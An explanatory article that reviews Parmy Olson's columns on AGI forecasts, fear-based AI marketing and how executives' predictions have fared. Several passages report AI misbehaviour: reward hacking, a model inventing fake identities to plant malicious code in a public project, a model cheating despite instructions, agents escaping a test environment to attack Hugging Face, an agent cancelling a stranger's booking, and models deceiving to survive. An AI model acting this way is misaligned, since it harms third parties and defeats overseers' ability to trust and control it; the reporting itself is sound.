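# Parmy Olson's columns on AGI claims, AI hype and the marketing of AI companies

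## Who is Parmy Olson, and what are the columns about?

Parmy Olson is a technology columnist at Bloomberg Opinion, the commentary section of the news company Bloomberg. Since 2023, many of her columns have covered the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models and what their chief executives tell the public. The executives have claimed, for example, that machines as able as people will arrive within a few years and that those machines might be dangerous. Olson distrusts much of this talk but does not dismiss all of it. In September 2026, she criticised one chief executive's warning about AI for being too mild.

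### Career and book

Olson ran Forbes's London bureau from 2008 to 2012, then moved to its San Francisco office. Her first book, *We Are Anonymous* (2012), was about the hacker collective Anonymous. She began writing about AI at Forbes in 2016, according to Pan Macmillan's biography, *Parmy Olson*, and later joined the Wall Street Journal. There, according to Porchlight Books' profile, also titled *Parmy Olson*, she investigated companies that exaggerated what their AI could do and was the first to report a secret effort by Google's top AI lab to break away from Google. So she was checking AI companies' claims before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

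Olson was writing for Bloomberg Opinion by December 2022, and she still is. Some older profiles place her at the Journal, but the byline on her *AI agents are a solution looking for a problem*, published on 12 November 2026, lists Bloomberg Opinion as her employer.

*Supremacy: AI, ChatGPT and the Race That Will Change the World* (2024) follows the rivalry between the AI labs OpenAI and DeepMind, and what the Los Angeles Times (2024) called the "corporate maneuvering" behind the technology. It won the Financial Times and Schroders Business Book of the Year for 2024, according to SXSW London's *Parmy Olson*.

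A column from the week of 9 September 2024, "AI Started As A Dream To Save Humanity. Then, Big Tech Took Over.", made a similar argument. *Parmy Olson*, the Indian broadcaster NDTV's page of her columns, summarizes it as arguing that science-fiction scenarios have distracted people from more insidious harms. In *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, Olson (2026) wrote that the dangers of trying to build superintelligent systems "may simply be too great", which is much closer to the scenarios the 2024 column had treated as a distraction.

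### AGI, superintelligence and the missing test

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best human experts in nearly every field. Neither term has an agreed test, and people in the industry use both loosely.

In remarks to Politico that Naked Capitalism's *Coffee Break* (2025) quotes, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said he expected that in another couple of years it would be plausible for AI to make scientific discoveries that humans cannot make on their own, and that this would "start to feel like something we could properly call superintelligence". This marker is better than nothing because it names an event. But it is a lower bar than the definition above, because a system could make such discoveries in mathematics and still be worse than a good lawyer at law. It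 is also hard to settle whether humans could have made a discovery on their own. Even if an AI proved a theorem that had defeated mathematicians for a century, someone could argue that mathematicians would eventually have proved it.

A forecast of AGI needs a test for whether AGI has arrived, as well as a date. Without that test, a company can claim AGI on the basis of a modest system, or miss its date and say it meant something more ambitious. Two people can also argue about "AGI by 2030" while expecting the same machines. Critics are tempted to raise the standard each time a model meets it, and a columnist who doubts AGI claims is as susceptible to this as anyone.

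Olson's own usage is loose too. Her September 2026 column refers to "expensive frontier tools like superintelligence", as though superintelligence were a product that businesses were declining to buy. No such product exists under the definition above. She appears to mean the largest and most expensive current models.

A capability claim, by contrast, is a checkable statement that a particular system can do a particular thing, such as order a meal or find a flaw in a piece of software.

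### The companies and the people who run them

Most of the columns on this subject concern three companies. OpenAI, which Altman runs, makes ChatGPT. Its main backers include Microsoft and the Japanese investment group SoftBank, which, according to Naked Capitalism, sold its entire stake in the chipmaker Nvidia to invest in OpenAI. Google DeepMind is Google's AI lab, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, owns it outright. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the original DeepMind, leads the lab.

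Anthropic, whose chief executive is Dario Amodei, makes the Claude models. Its founders were former OpenAI staff who thought that company too relaxed about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic. In her early February 2026 column *Anthropic's secret weapon is its cult of safety*, Olson put the company's staff at roughly 2,000, about half of OpenAI's, and reported that it was raising $10 billion at a $350 billion valuation.

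OpenAI and Anthropic both began with a promise to be more responsible than the big technology companies. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, argue that market incentives then turned both into the kind of corporation their founders had feared. Olson tells much the same story about OpenAI, but her view of Anthropic has been less settled. In February 2026 she called its obsession with safety unusual in an industry prone to mission drift, and thought it helped the company ship products quickly because the staff agreed on their purpose. But she pointed out that Amodei's concern for safety did not seem to extend to the safety of people's jobs. In September she wrote that Amodei "still wants it both ways".

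### The main columns by date

Most of the dates below are from reprints, so Bloomberg may have published the columns a few days earlier. Several of the dates come from the list of earlier columns that the website Jewish World Review prints under Olson's November 2026 column.

- **28 March 2023:** *There's no such thing as artificial intelligence*, on the term itself.
- **December 2023:** a column on Google's promotional video for its Gemini model.
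- **9 September 2024:** *AI Started As A Dream To Save Humanity. Then, Big Tech Took Over*, on who ended up in control.
- **22 November 2024:** Olson (2024), in the Taipei Times, on why a pause in AI progress would help businesses and regulators.
- **29 May 2025:** *AI sometimes deceives to survive. Does anybody care?*, on deceptive behaviour in models.
- **12 June 2025:** *College grads are lab rats in the great AI experiment*, on graduates.
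- **26 December 2025:** *AI is getting dangerously good at political persuasion*.
- **Early February 2026:** *Anthropic's secret weapon is its cult of safety*, on the company's culture and its output.
- **18 August 2026:** Olson (2026), in *AI's original sin is written into its training*, on why models deceive people.
- **31 August 2026:** *Google's AI Is Killing the Web. Now The Web Is Fighting Back*.
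- **14 September 2026:** *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, on Amodei's proposal to slow research.
- **12 November 2026:** *AI agents are a solution looking for a problem*, on weak demand for AI that carries out tasks.

Olson clearly thinks AI works, and in several of these columns she worries that it works too well, or in ways its makers did not intend. Her November 2024 column has probably aged worst. In it she compared generative AI to a bullet train that had slowed at a station, and welcomed the break for everyone else. The break was short, and less than two years later she was describing AI agents that had escaped a test environment and hacked another company.

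The August 2026 column is the most technical of the recent ones. Olson blames deception on reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model receives a numerical score for each answer, with better answers scoring higher. Training strengthens whatever behaviour led to a high score, including shortcuts and tricks that score as well as honest work. Researchers call the result reward hacking. In her main example, the British government's AI Security Institute gave a cybersecurity challenge to an Anthropic model whose guardrails against hacking had been removed. When ordinary methods failed, the model invented fake identities, posed as software developers and tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. In another example, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told an OpenAI model released in 2025 not to cheat, and the model cheated just as often as before.

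These cases support the claim that instructions alone do not stop the behaviour. They are weaker support for Olson's larger suggestion that the training method may be one of the biggest obstacles to aligning AI with human values. For that she relies on Connor Leahy, who now runs the US arm of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against building superintelligence. Olson states his affiliation.

Olson has also reported two findings about Anthropic's models that seem to conflict but can both be true. In February she cited a ranking by researchers at Scale AI that placed the company's models among the most honest on the market. In August she reported that one of them, Mythos 5, took most of the "unsanctioned" actions in the institute's latest tests. The ranking, as she describes it, rewards a model for admitting that it does not know something, while the institute was watching what models do when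 a task is too hard to finish by the rules.

### How the columns reach readers

Bloomberg keeps the original columns behind a paywall. Tribune Content Agency, which sells articles to other publications, distributes them, and outlets such as Newsday, the Taipei Times, NDTV and the website ArcaMax reprint them. The reprint of Olson's February 2026 column ends with a notice that it reflects her personal views and not necessarily those of Bloomberg or its editorial board.

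The columns are opinion pieces, but they contain reporting. Olson interviews people inside the companies, and for the August column she sought comment from the employer of an Australian man whose AI agent had cancelled a stranger's gym booking to move him up a waiting list. The cancellation is a reported fact, from which she predicts that agents may come to treat other people as obstacles.

Headlines need more care because editors usually write them, and an outlet that buys a column can replace the headline. Jewish World Review lists an April 2026 column under a headline that begins "If you're 'doom-scrolling'" and misspells "deserve", which looks more like the website's work than Bloomberg's. Publication dates also vary between outlets. Newsday ran the August column on the 18th and Jewish World Review on the 24th. Quotations should therefore come from the body of the column and be cited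 with the date of the copy used.

In the November 2026 column, for example, the headline makes a stronger claim than the text. The headline calls agents "a solution looking for a problem". In the text, Olson says only that they "may still be a hammer looking for a nail", acknowledges that the technology might still be experimental, and spends several paragraphs on agents that people seem to like. One of them, Meta's Muse, reached 10 million users in the United States and Canada in about six weeks, and more than a quarter of them used it daily.

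### What Olson asks of a company

In most of the columns, Olson asks at least one of three questions about an AI company: whether its forecast is sound, who gains from the forecast, and whether the product does what the company shows. This grouping is meant to help readers and is not Olson's own.

The September 2026 column examines a forecast by Amodei rather than the more obvious choices, Altman's and Hassabis's dates for AGI. Amodei had written that within 6 to 12 months the kind of swarm of AI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, "could be capable of taking over the entire internet". Olson mentions his tendency to exaggerate, citing his warning of a white-collar "bloodbath", but still calls the new prospect alarming. This is a weak test of the forecast because she doesn't estimate how likely the takeover is, and her example of exaggeration can't be judged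 yet. As she had reported in February, the earlier warning was that AI could eliminate up to half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years of May 2025, so it could still prove right by 2030.

In the same column, Olson asks who gains. Amodei had agreed with Jacob Coxon, a former employee who wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "Unsurprisingly", Olson remarks, Amodei also picked up Coxon's point that Anthropic was the safest company to build it. This is a milder version of her argument that fear sells. She demands that Anthropic halt its most advanced research, especially work on agents that can build their own successors, and cites the voluntary moratorium that biologists called on certain gene-splicing experiments in 1974.

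Olson expects the objection that a halt would ruin Anthropic. She answers that many businesses want smaller, cheaper models anyway, and that Anthropic could do well by helping customers use what it has already built. As evidence, she notes that OpenAI cut the price of its small Luna model by 80% in July as corporate customers looked harder at their spending. The price cut suggests that customers care about cost, but an investor in Anthropic would also want to know whether they would stay with a company whose models had stopped improving while its rivals' had not, and it is little evidence of that.

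Olson examines whether products do what companies show in several columns, including an early one from December 2023 on the Gemini video and, most recently, one on agents. She reports that agents arranged 500 food deliveries and four rides out of 320 million trips on Uber and Uber Eats in the week of Halloween. A review by the research firm Gartner found that fewer than 10% of businesses' agent deployments were producing a "robust" return. By Olson's account, the use of agents would need to grow by around 2,000% to 3,000% to justify the spending on data centres.

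The Uber figure is striking, but it covers one company in one week, and hailing a car is already easy without an agent. Olson wrote in August that agent use was still largely limited to software developers and technology enthusiasts, and a count of taxi rides misses much of what developers do with agents. She gives no source or calculation for her growth figure, so a reader cannot tell what level of use it starts from. The column makes a good case that the general public had not adopted agents by the autumn of 2026. It gives much less evidence that agents cannot do the work, and in places, such as the passages on matching invoices and answering payroll questions, it says that they can.

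## What is wrong, in Olson's view, with forecasts of AGI?

Olson complains that company heads who forecast AGI seldom explain how they arrived at the date or say what would count as AGI. She made the first point in January 2025 and the second in March. AI has since advanced faster than most people outside the companies expected, so readers can now weigh her scepticism against evidence that did not exist when she wrote.

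### Altman's "totally random" date

The January column, *Be Wary Of Sam Altman's AI Doublespeak* (2025), reprinted by NDTV, opens with an interview that Altman gave to Bloomberg Businessweek. He admitted that he had once picked a "totally random" date for AGI, 2025, ten years after OpenAI's founding. He also said AGI would "probably get developed during this president's term", meaning Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. By Olson's account, he wrote in a blog post that day that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 and "materially change the output of companies".

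Olson thinks the admission helps to sell the new forecast. A man who admits that he guessed before seems honest, so people trust his next guess more than they should. She offers no evidence that readers respond this way, though it is plausible. The admission should count against the new date unless Altman had found a better method since. Olson doesn't consider that he might have, since he could study ten years of working models in 2025 and had none when he founded the company. Altman did offer a reason of sorts that January, though outsiders could not check it. He wrote that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI", a line that Goldman (2025) quotes in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*.

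Goldman also reports that in late 2024 Altman told a podcast run by Y Combinator, the start-up investor, that AGI might arrive in 2025. So he was still promoting the date shortly before he called it random. On 20 January 2025, *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl* (Nolan, 2025) described him trying to calm rumours that OpenAI had secretly achieved AGI. This fits Olson's picture of someone "modulating between humility and hype", although critics should want executives to correct false rumours about their own companies.

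Olson compares Altman's salesmanship to that of Elon Musk, who promised self-driving taxis by 2020, and Steve Jobs, whom people mocked for his "reality distortion field". She considers Altman's more sophisticated because he mixes it with apparent frankness, as when he tweeted that OpenAI was losing money because its premium service was too popular. She also thinks more depends on it, because Musk sold cars and rockets, while Altman's forecasts can sway governments and businesses that are afraid of being left behind.

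Her other example is nuclear fusion. When Bloomberg asked about AI's energy use, Altman replied, "Fusion is gonna work," then "Soon," and then narrowed his claim to say that there would soon be a demonstration of net-gain fusion, meaning fusion that releases more energy than it consumes. Olson says he was deflecting a question about a real constraint on his plans. Anyone could check whether a demonstration had achieved net gain, but Altman gave no date for it, whereas his AGI forecast gave a date but no way to check whether AGI had been reached.

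Olson's argument about regulation depends on two messages combined: that AGI is about to arrive, which makes ordinary rule-making look too slow to bother with, and that its arrival will be uneventful, which leaves little to make rules about. Altman had given the second message at the New York Times's DealBook Summit in December 2024, when he said, "AGI can get built, the world goes on mostly the same way." Olson thought this would appeal to Trump, who already leaned towards light regulation and whose inaugural fund was receiving $1 million from Altman. She also saw signs of a wider retreat, including the renaming of the international AI Safety Summit as the AI Action Summit.

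The column shows that Altman's message suited politicians who wanted fewer rules, but not that he changed anyone's mind, since by Olson's account Trump already leaned that way. Predicting that AGI is near can also support the case for more rules. In Axios' *DeepMind CEO*, from May 2026, Hassabis said he had chosen "a little bit provocative" words about AGI to make governments prepare for it, and he welcomed the prospect of a US order requiring tests before companies release new models. Altman's assurance that the world would barely notice AGI probably weakens the case for rules more than his near date does.

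### A goal without a definition

In *Tech Giants, Stop Trying To Build Godlike AI*, published in March, Olson (2025) turned from the dates of the forecasts to the meaning of AGI. Amodei expected AGI by 2027, and Masayoshi Son, the head of SoftBank, expected it in two or three years. Yet Hassabis described AGI as software that performs "at human level", while Altman said it would "outperform humans". A system that only equalled people would meet Hassabis's description but not Altman's. Olson acknowledges that both men, and Amodei, often discuss how hard AGI is to define. She takes "little comfort" from this, since they are racing to build it anyway.

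She also quotes Altman as saying that AGI was "a few thousand days" away. Three thousand days is more than eight years, longer than a presidential term. Altman was probably talking about superintelligence, and if so, Olson has conflated the two terms she criticizes as loose.

Olson's main support is a position paper by sixteen researchers, *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul et al., 2025), which argues that the pursuit of AGI leads the field into six "traps". The most relevant to forecasting is the illusion of consensus, in which people use the same word and assume they share a goal. Another is bad science. If researchers don't specify what they are trying to build, almost any result can count as progress towards it and no result can refute the claim. The other four are letting incentives or luck select a goal with little merit, using "generality"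 to postpone deciding what a tool is for, treating a choice about values as purely technical, and leaving out the people and disciplines that the technology affects.

Their best example is OpenAI, which in 2018 publicly defined AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". According to press reports the authors cite, OpenAI and Microsoft later agreed that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. An excellent but unprofitable system would meet only the public definition, while a very popular product might meet the private one even if it did most jobs badly.

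Blili-Hamelin and colleagues take seriously the reply that researchers should just define AGI better. They concede that work like a 2023 proposal by Morris and colleagues for levels of AGI, similar to the levels engineers use for self-driving cars, might avoid some of the traps. But they object that people want AGI to be a single goal for the whole field, while they themselves favor many specific goals, and that the word attracts hype however carefully anyone defines it. This is a reasonable argument about how to direct research, but a much weaker one against forecasts. A prediction that a system will reach a stated level on the Morris scale by 2030 would answer most of Olson's complaint about vagueness.

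Olson would rather have companies aim to cut medical diagnostic errors by 30%, raise students' proficiency in maths by 15%, or reduce the carbon emissions of energy grids by 20%. The figures are her own illustrations and don't come from the paper. These goals are easier to check than AGI, but they are incomplete. A hospital would have to know which diagnoses count, what error rate to start from and who decides that a diagnosis was wrong, and none of the three goals has a deadline. Olson also doesn't address a practical argument for generality, that one capable model might help with all three.

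A forecast with a vague goal can still be informative. "It will be hot tomorrow" names no temperature, but snow would refute it. Similarly, if AI had stopped improving in March 2025, every forecast that Olson listed would have failed under every definition she quoted. The forecasts therefore ruled out a stall, which many people at the time thought was likely. Vagueness becomes a problem when systems are good enough to meet some definitions but not others, because the company can then pick the definition that suits it. OpenAI reached that point in 2026.

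### Hassabis and the test of products

Hassabis and Altman both set out to build AGI for the good of humanity, and Olson says in the March column that commercial competition has since pushed those aims aside. She gives forecast dates for AGI from Altman, Amodei and Son, but none from Hassabis.

By December 2025 Olson was judging Hassabis differently. In *Google's chess master is working on AI's killer app*, she asks whether he can turn research into a product. He had long argued that chatbots were not the only route to powerful AI and that the next advance would come from world models, systems trained to predict how physical surroundings change. Google planned to launch smart glasses in 2026, and Olson imagines a pair that keeps track of where the wearer left the keys and predicts what might happen next in the room. She writes that such glasses could vindicate him if they sold well.

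She gives him a good deal of credit for smoothing over rivalries between Google's two AI units and for the success of the company's Gemini 3 model, which led Altman to declare a "code red" at OpenAI. But she calls his commercial record "sobering". AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won him a share of a Nobel Prize, was speeding up the work of 3 million scientists but had not yet led to a drug approved by the US Food and Drug Administration.

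That remark is hard to reconcile with the March column. AlphaFold is close to what Olson had asked for, a system with a narrow, measurable goal. It met that goal, and she then criticized it for not having led to a drug. She has a point, since a protein structure doesn't help patients by itself. But developing a drug commonly takes ten years or more, so the lack of one by 2025 is weak evidence against AlphaFold. It does suggest that a clear metric does not guarantee the human benefit she wanted from it.

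Olson's columns of January, March and December 2025 don't examine any of the dates Hassabis has given for AGI. In May 2026 he told Axios that he still broadly expected AGI around 2030 and now thought 2029 possible. He based this on his growing confidence that the industry had found the right technical path and on the progress of agents, whose next year he called "a little bit like a practice run". Those are some grounds for a forecast, though he offered no calculation. 2029 is also within a year or so of the end of Trump's term, so he and Altman were not far apart. Olson's objection to Altman, that candour can make a speculative date more persuasive, applies fairly well to Hassabis too, since he admits choosing provocative words while repeating his forecast.

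### How the forecasts have turned out

Olson's January column is mostly about whether AGI forecasts are well grounded, which doesn't settle whether they will come true. The dates given in most of the forecasts have not yet arrived. The table adds two forecasts that Gizmodo quoted in 2025, Musk's and a fuller version of Amodei's.

| Who | Forecast | Deadline | Standing in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
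| Altman | Agents join the workforce and change companies' output | End of 2025 | True in software, little sign of it in the wider economy |
| Musk | AI more intelligent than any single human | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Amodei | AI better than almost all humans at almost all things | End of 2027 | Open |
| Son | AGI in two or three years | Early 2028 | Open |
| Altman | AGI "probably" within Trump's term | January 2029 | Open |
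| Hassabis | AGI around 2030, perhaps 2029 | About 2030 | Open |

Musk's forecast of a system more intelligent than any human is the clearest failure. Such a system should have scored higher than 72.6% on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, but that was the best score at the end of 2025, according to the research group Epoch AI.

Altman's forecast about agents is harder to judge. Hassabis said in May 2026 that coding agents were making engineers "much more productive", which supports the forecast for software companies. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could work directly inside other programs. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, describes a demonstration in which the model formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while looking for food and booking a tennis court. The most dramatic evidence of what agents could do was the July attack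 on Hugging Face by an agent running on two OpenAI models, which Fortune (2026) reported was trying to cheat on an evaluation. But all of this came after Altman's deadline, and large effects on economic output had still not appeared by October 2026.

Altman's statements about AGI since the January column strongly support Olson's view. By August 2025, Goldman reports, he was saying that "AGI" was not a useful term. According to Windows Central, he told the Big Technology Podcast that AGI "kinda went whooshing by" and that "we never defined that", although OpenAI had published a definition in 2018. For a Forbes profile in early 2026, he said that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later he called this "a spiritual statement, not a literal one" and conceded that AGI still needed "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs", according to techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost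 declares AGI*. That February, in New Delhi, he said AGI felt "pretty close at this point", according to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world "not prepared" as AGI feels close* (2026). In July he said that "we are now, like, in the singularity", meaning the point at which machines surpass human abilities.

OpenAI's leaders have made statements about AGI that cannot all be true under a single definition. Days before Astra's release, Altman called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to AInauten's *OpenAI hails 'new era of artificial general intelligence' with Astra model release*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then ended the launch briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." He told reporters he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* also quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing".

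Outside experts were not persuaded. The group behind ARC-AGI-3, a test of how efficiently a system adapts to new problems, called Astra meaningful progress but said it was not claiming the model was AGI. One researcher told Information Age, an Australian technology publication, that there would probably never be a single test for AGI, because the intelligence it describes is "general". By OpenAI's 2018 definition, the company would have to show that its models outperform people at most economically valuable work, and a contract, a game and a tennis booking are far from enough to show that.

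But readers who concluded from all this that AI itself was overhyped made a worse mistake than the people who believed the executives. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting world events, and the general public expected the slowest progress, and AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised within six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months.

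The biggest surprise came in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would not solve a problem on a par with the Millennium Prize problems, famously hard questions that each carry a $1 million prize, until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one in September 2026, and by October, Todd reports, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was among the few who predicted it. When he did so in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

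Todd's verdict needs some qualification. He argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so the result supports his own position, although he also reports his misses. "Almost everyone" also depends on which forecasters are counted. Epoch AI found that the median answers in a survey of forecasts for 2025 were mostly close. Respondents expected AI to score 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of that year, and it scored 40.7%. Todd, who was more bullish than most of the panel he joined in August 2025, expected only 32% by the end of 2026. The panel's experts and superforecasters have since moved towards the companies' view, raising their expectations of AI's impact between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

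Olson told readers to take all of Altman's pronouncements "with a large pinch of salt". That advice has held up for his reasoning, but his forecasts of how fast AI would improve deserved only a little skepticism. Nobody can yet say how much to doubt the AGI dates, because Todd scored short-range forecasts, mostly of test results and revenue. If AGI also took up to three times as long as Altman's four-year forecast, it would arrive between 2029 and 2037. But that pattern comes from promises about the next six months and may not hold over several years.

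## How does talk of AGI and its dangers help the companies, according to Olson?

Since 2023 Olson has argued that AI companies gain from frightening people about their own products. The fears have shifted from extinction to lost jobs and cyberattacks, and her account of whom the companies are trying to impress has changed too.

### Extinction as an advertisement

In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The next month Olson wrote in *We should worry more about AI's creators than AI itself* that, on the face of it, it was "ludicrous" for this idea to have become ordinary dinner-table conversation. She gave two reasons why this was good news for the leading companies.

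One way it helps is by making the technology seem powerful. A manager who hears that AI might someday wipe out humanity may conclude that it could do a great deal for the business today. Olson thinks vague warnings work best, because people imagine the details themselves. She cites DeepMind as a precedent, writing that more than a decade earlier, its co-founders Hassabis and Shane Legg talked openly about the existential threat of AGI when they asked venture capitalists such as Peter Thiel for funding, and they "got the money they needed".

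The story shows that talk of danger did not scare investors off. It is much weaker evidence that the danger attracted them, because Hassabis and Legg were also promising a machine that could surpass human abilities, and an investor might want a share of that whether or not it was safe. Not every company selling AI chose this pitch, either. Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella told WIRED in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up", and as early as 2016 Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid.

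Olson also argues that worrying about a distant apocalypse leaves people with less attention for efforts to regulate the companies now. When she wrote, the European Union was about to vote on its AI Act, which would force OpenAI to disclose the copyrighted material it had used to develop ChatGPT, and an advocacy group had asked the US Federal Trade Commission to investigate the company. She points to what happened to researchers who studied harms that AI was already causing. Google fired Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had worked on a paper about the biases and opacity of large language models, and Microsoft and Twitter dismantled their AI ethics teams.

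These cases are good evidence that the companies disliked scrutiny. They don't show that the companies used talk of extinction to escape it, because the firings and most of the cuts came before the warnings of 2023 made headlines. The two measures Olson named also went ahead. The commission opened an investigation of OpenAI in July 2023, and in 2024 the EU adopted the AI Act, which requires model makers to publish a summary of their training content. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* lists misinformation, job displacement and data privacy as the public's main concerns about AI, well ahead of risks to human civilization. Olson could reply that the rules would have been tougher without the distraction, which is possible but hard to check.

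Other critics still make the argument. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who told the BBC that the warnings draw attention away from environmental destruction and exploited labour. Kayser-Bril's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (2026) compares the AI companies with the cigarette makers who met in December 1953 and decided to answer evidence against smoking by calling for more research. He says the AI companies obscure present risks by talking about potential future ones. But the cigarette makers cast doubt on the idea that their product killed people, whereas the heads of AI companies volunteered that theirs might, and any regulator can quote that back to them.

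A company can also profit from a warning that is true. Smoke alarm makers benefit from talking about fires, but fires are still a real danger. Olson's argument is therefore about how much to trust what executives say, and it doesn't settle how large the danger is. She partly accepts this, writing that she has "no issue" with the scientists who have long wanted AI systems to share human values.

One such scientist is Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. Fortune (2023) reported that he was the only one of the three who had not taken a job with a technology giant. He had worried for years about lost jobs, automated weapons and biased data before he joined the 2023 call for a six-month pause on developing the most powerful AI systems. In his case, at least, fear of those systems grew out of his earlier concerns and did not distract him from them.

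Capital Brief quotes Altman saying at a conference in 2015, years before OpenAI had a product to sell, that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be "great companies" in the meantime. So he didn't invent the fear to advertise ChatGPT, though he saw the business opportunity from the start.

### From extinction to jobs and cyberattacks

By the spring of 2026 the warnings had become more specific, and executives were talking about jobs and computer security instead of extinction. Olson (2026), in *AI's White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, published on 9 April, calls fear "the ultimate sales pitch" and describes talk of extinction as passé. Amodei had repeated his warning about entry-level office jobs in January. Anthropic had then announced that its new model, Mythos, could find flaws in a wide range of software, and that only a few vetted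 companies, including Apple and Amazon, would get access.

In a video version of the argument, Olson adds that the companies now offer remedies for the problems they describe, and that a company that both creates a problem and solves it makes itself "indispensable". This fits Mythos well, because if the model finds dangerous flaws, the owners of the software need something at least as good to find them first, and Anthropic sells it. It fits the warnings about jobs less well. *Anthropic, OpenAI Try to Ease Public Anxiety* (2026) describes policies that OpenAI floated that month, including a four-day working week and a public wealth fund seeded with AI profits. OpenAI sells neither of these remedies, and the fund would take money from companies like it.

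The change also weakens Olson's 2023 explanation, in which much of the benefit to companies came from vagueness. Anthropic's statements about Mythos were specific enough for outsiders to check. Olson herself calls the evidence "unsettling" in the Straits Times copy of her column, *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, because the model had found previously unknown bugs in several operating systems that might let an attacker shut down computers or take control of them. Fortune reported that Bengio, who had no stake in the sale, said that month that Mythos's abilities made urgent international cooperation necessary.

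Altman sided with Olson on this occasion, dismissing Anthropic's presentation of Mythos as "fear-based marketing" in a podcast interview in April. The remark is useful evidence that people inside the industry think fear sells. But Altman was talking about a rival's product, and he had as much to gain from belittling it as Anthropic had from praising it. He had also signed the extinction statement himself less than three years earlier.

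### Does admitting a risk earn trust?

According to Olson, the warnings persuade people because candour is disarming. She also found Altman's "totally random" date for AGI disarming. According to the video, research shows that people are more likely to trust someone who acknowledges risks, but it names no study, so readers can't judge the research design or the size of the effect.

The claim resembles an old result in advertising research, that admitting a drawback can make an advertiser more believable. The drawbacks are usually small, though. A carmaker that admits its cars are expensive may well seem more honest, but the result may not carry over to a company that tells customers its product could end civilization.

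Some kinds of candour reduce trust. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, in which Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann tested how people react when someone admits to having used AI, for instance to grade students' work or write a cover letter. Trust fell in every experiment. The experiments don't refute Olson, because the people in them were admitting something about their own work, not warning others about a hazard. But they do rule out the simple version of her claim, that honesty about anything awkward increases trust.

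Public opinion, a rough check on Olson's argument, doesn't support it either. Seven of the ten leading AI brands lost net trust in the United States over the year to Morning Consult's 2026 report, and only Google's Gemini made notable gains. If the companies' frankness about AI's dangers was meant to win the public's trust, it has failed so far, though many things besides warnings affect these figures. In a reply quoted by Willison (2026), Amodei denied that warnings were the main cause and blamed a decades-old "crisis of trust" in companies, governments and the technology industry. He thought the most accurate criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they promised.

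The talk of danger may have worked on a narrower audience of business customers, who have more information when deciding what to buy than poll respondents do, and who were flocking to Anthropic in 2026. In February, however, Olson explained Anthropic's appeal by its models' greater willingness to admit ignorance, which is a feature of the product rather than an effect of Amodei's speeches.

### Softer warnings and the share sales

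In May 2026 both chief executives sounded more cheerful about work. Amodei told Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, that if AI automates 90% of a job, people will do the remaining 10%, which will expand to fill their time. Altman said he had been "pretty wrong" about AI's economic impact. Olson calls the change "fortuitously timed" in *The AI jobs crisis no one is talking about*, a June column mostly about how AI may make the remaining jobs duller and lonelier. Both men were preparing IPOs, so they had a new audience. Businesses had liked hearing that AI would cut their labour costs, but pension funds and ordinary investors were more likely to worry about an angry public and the regulation that might follow.

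Olson makes the reversal look bigger than it was. In June she wrote that Amodei had predicted the loss of "more than 50%" of entry-level office jobs, but in February she had written "up to 50%". His remark to Dimon is also consistent with the prediction. If people spend all their time on what used to be a tenth of the job, each of them does ten times as much of that work, and their employer will need fewer of them unless demand grows tenfold.

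The share sales have since had different outcomes. Anthropic (2026) announced on 18 November that it was selling shares at $83 each, above the expected range, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). That was more than four times its February valuation. Existing shareholders supplied only about 2.4% of the 980 million shares in the initial offer, so nearly all the money went to the company. Combs (2026) calls the IPO a record in *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX*. Together with a private share sale, it raised about $119.5 billion, although EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) notes an earlier expectation of a $2 trillion valuation.

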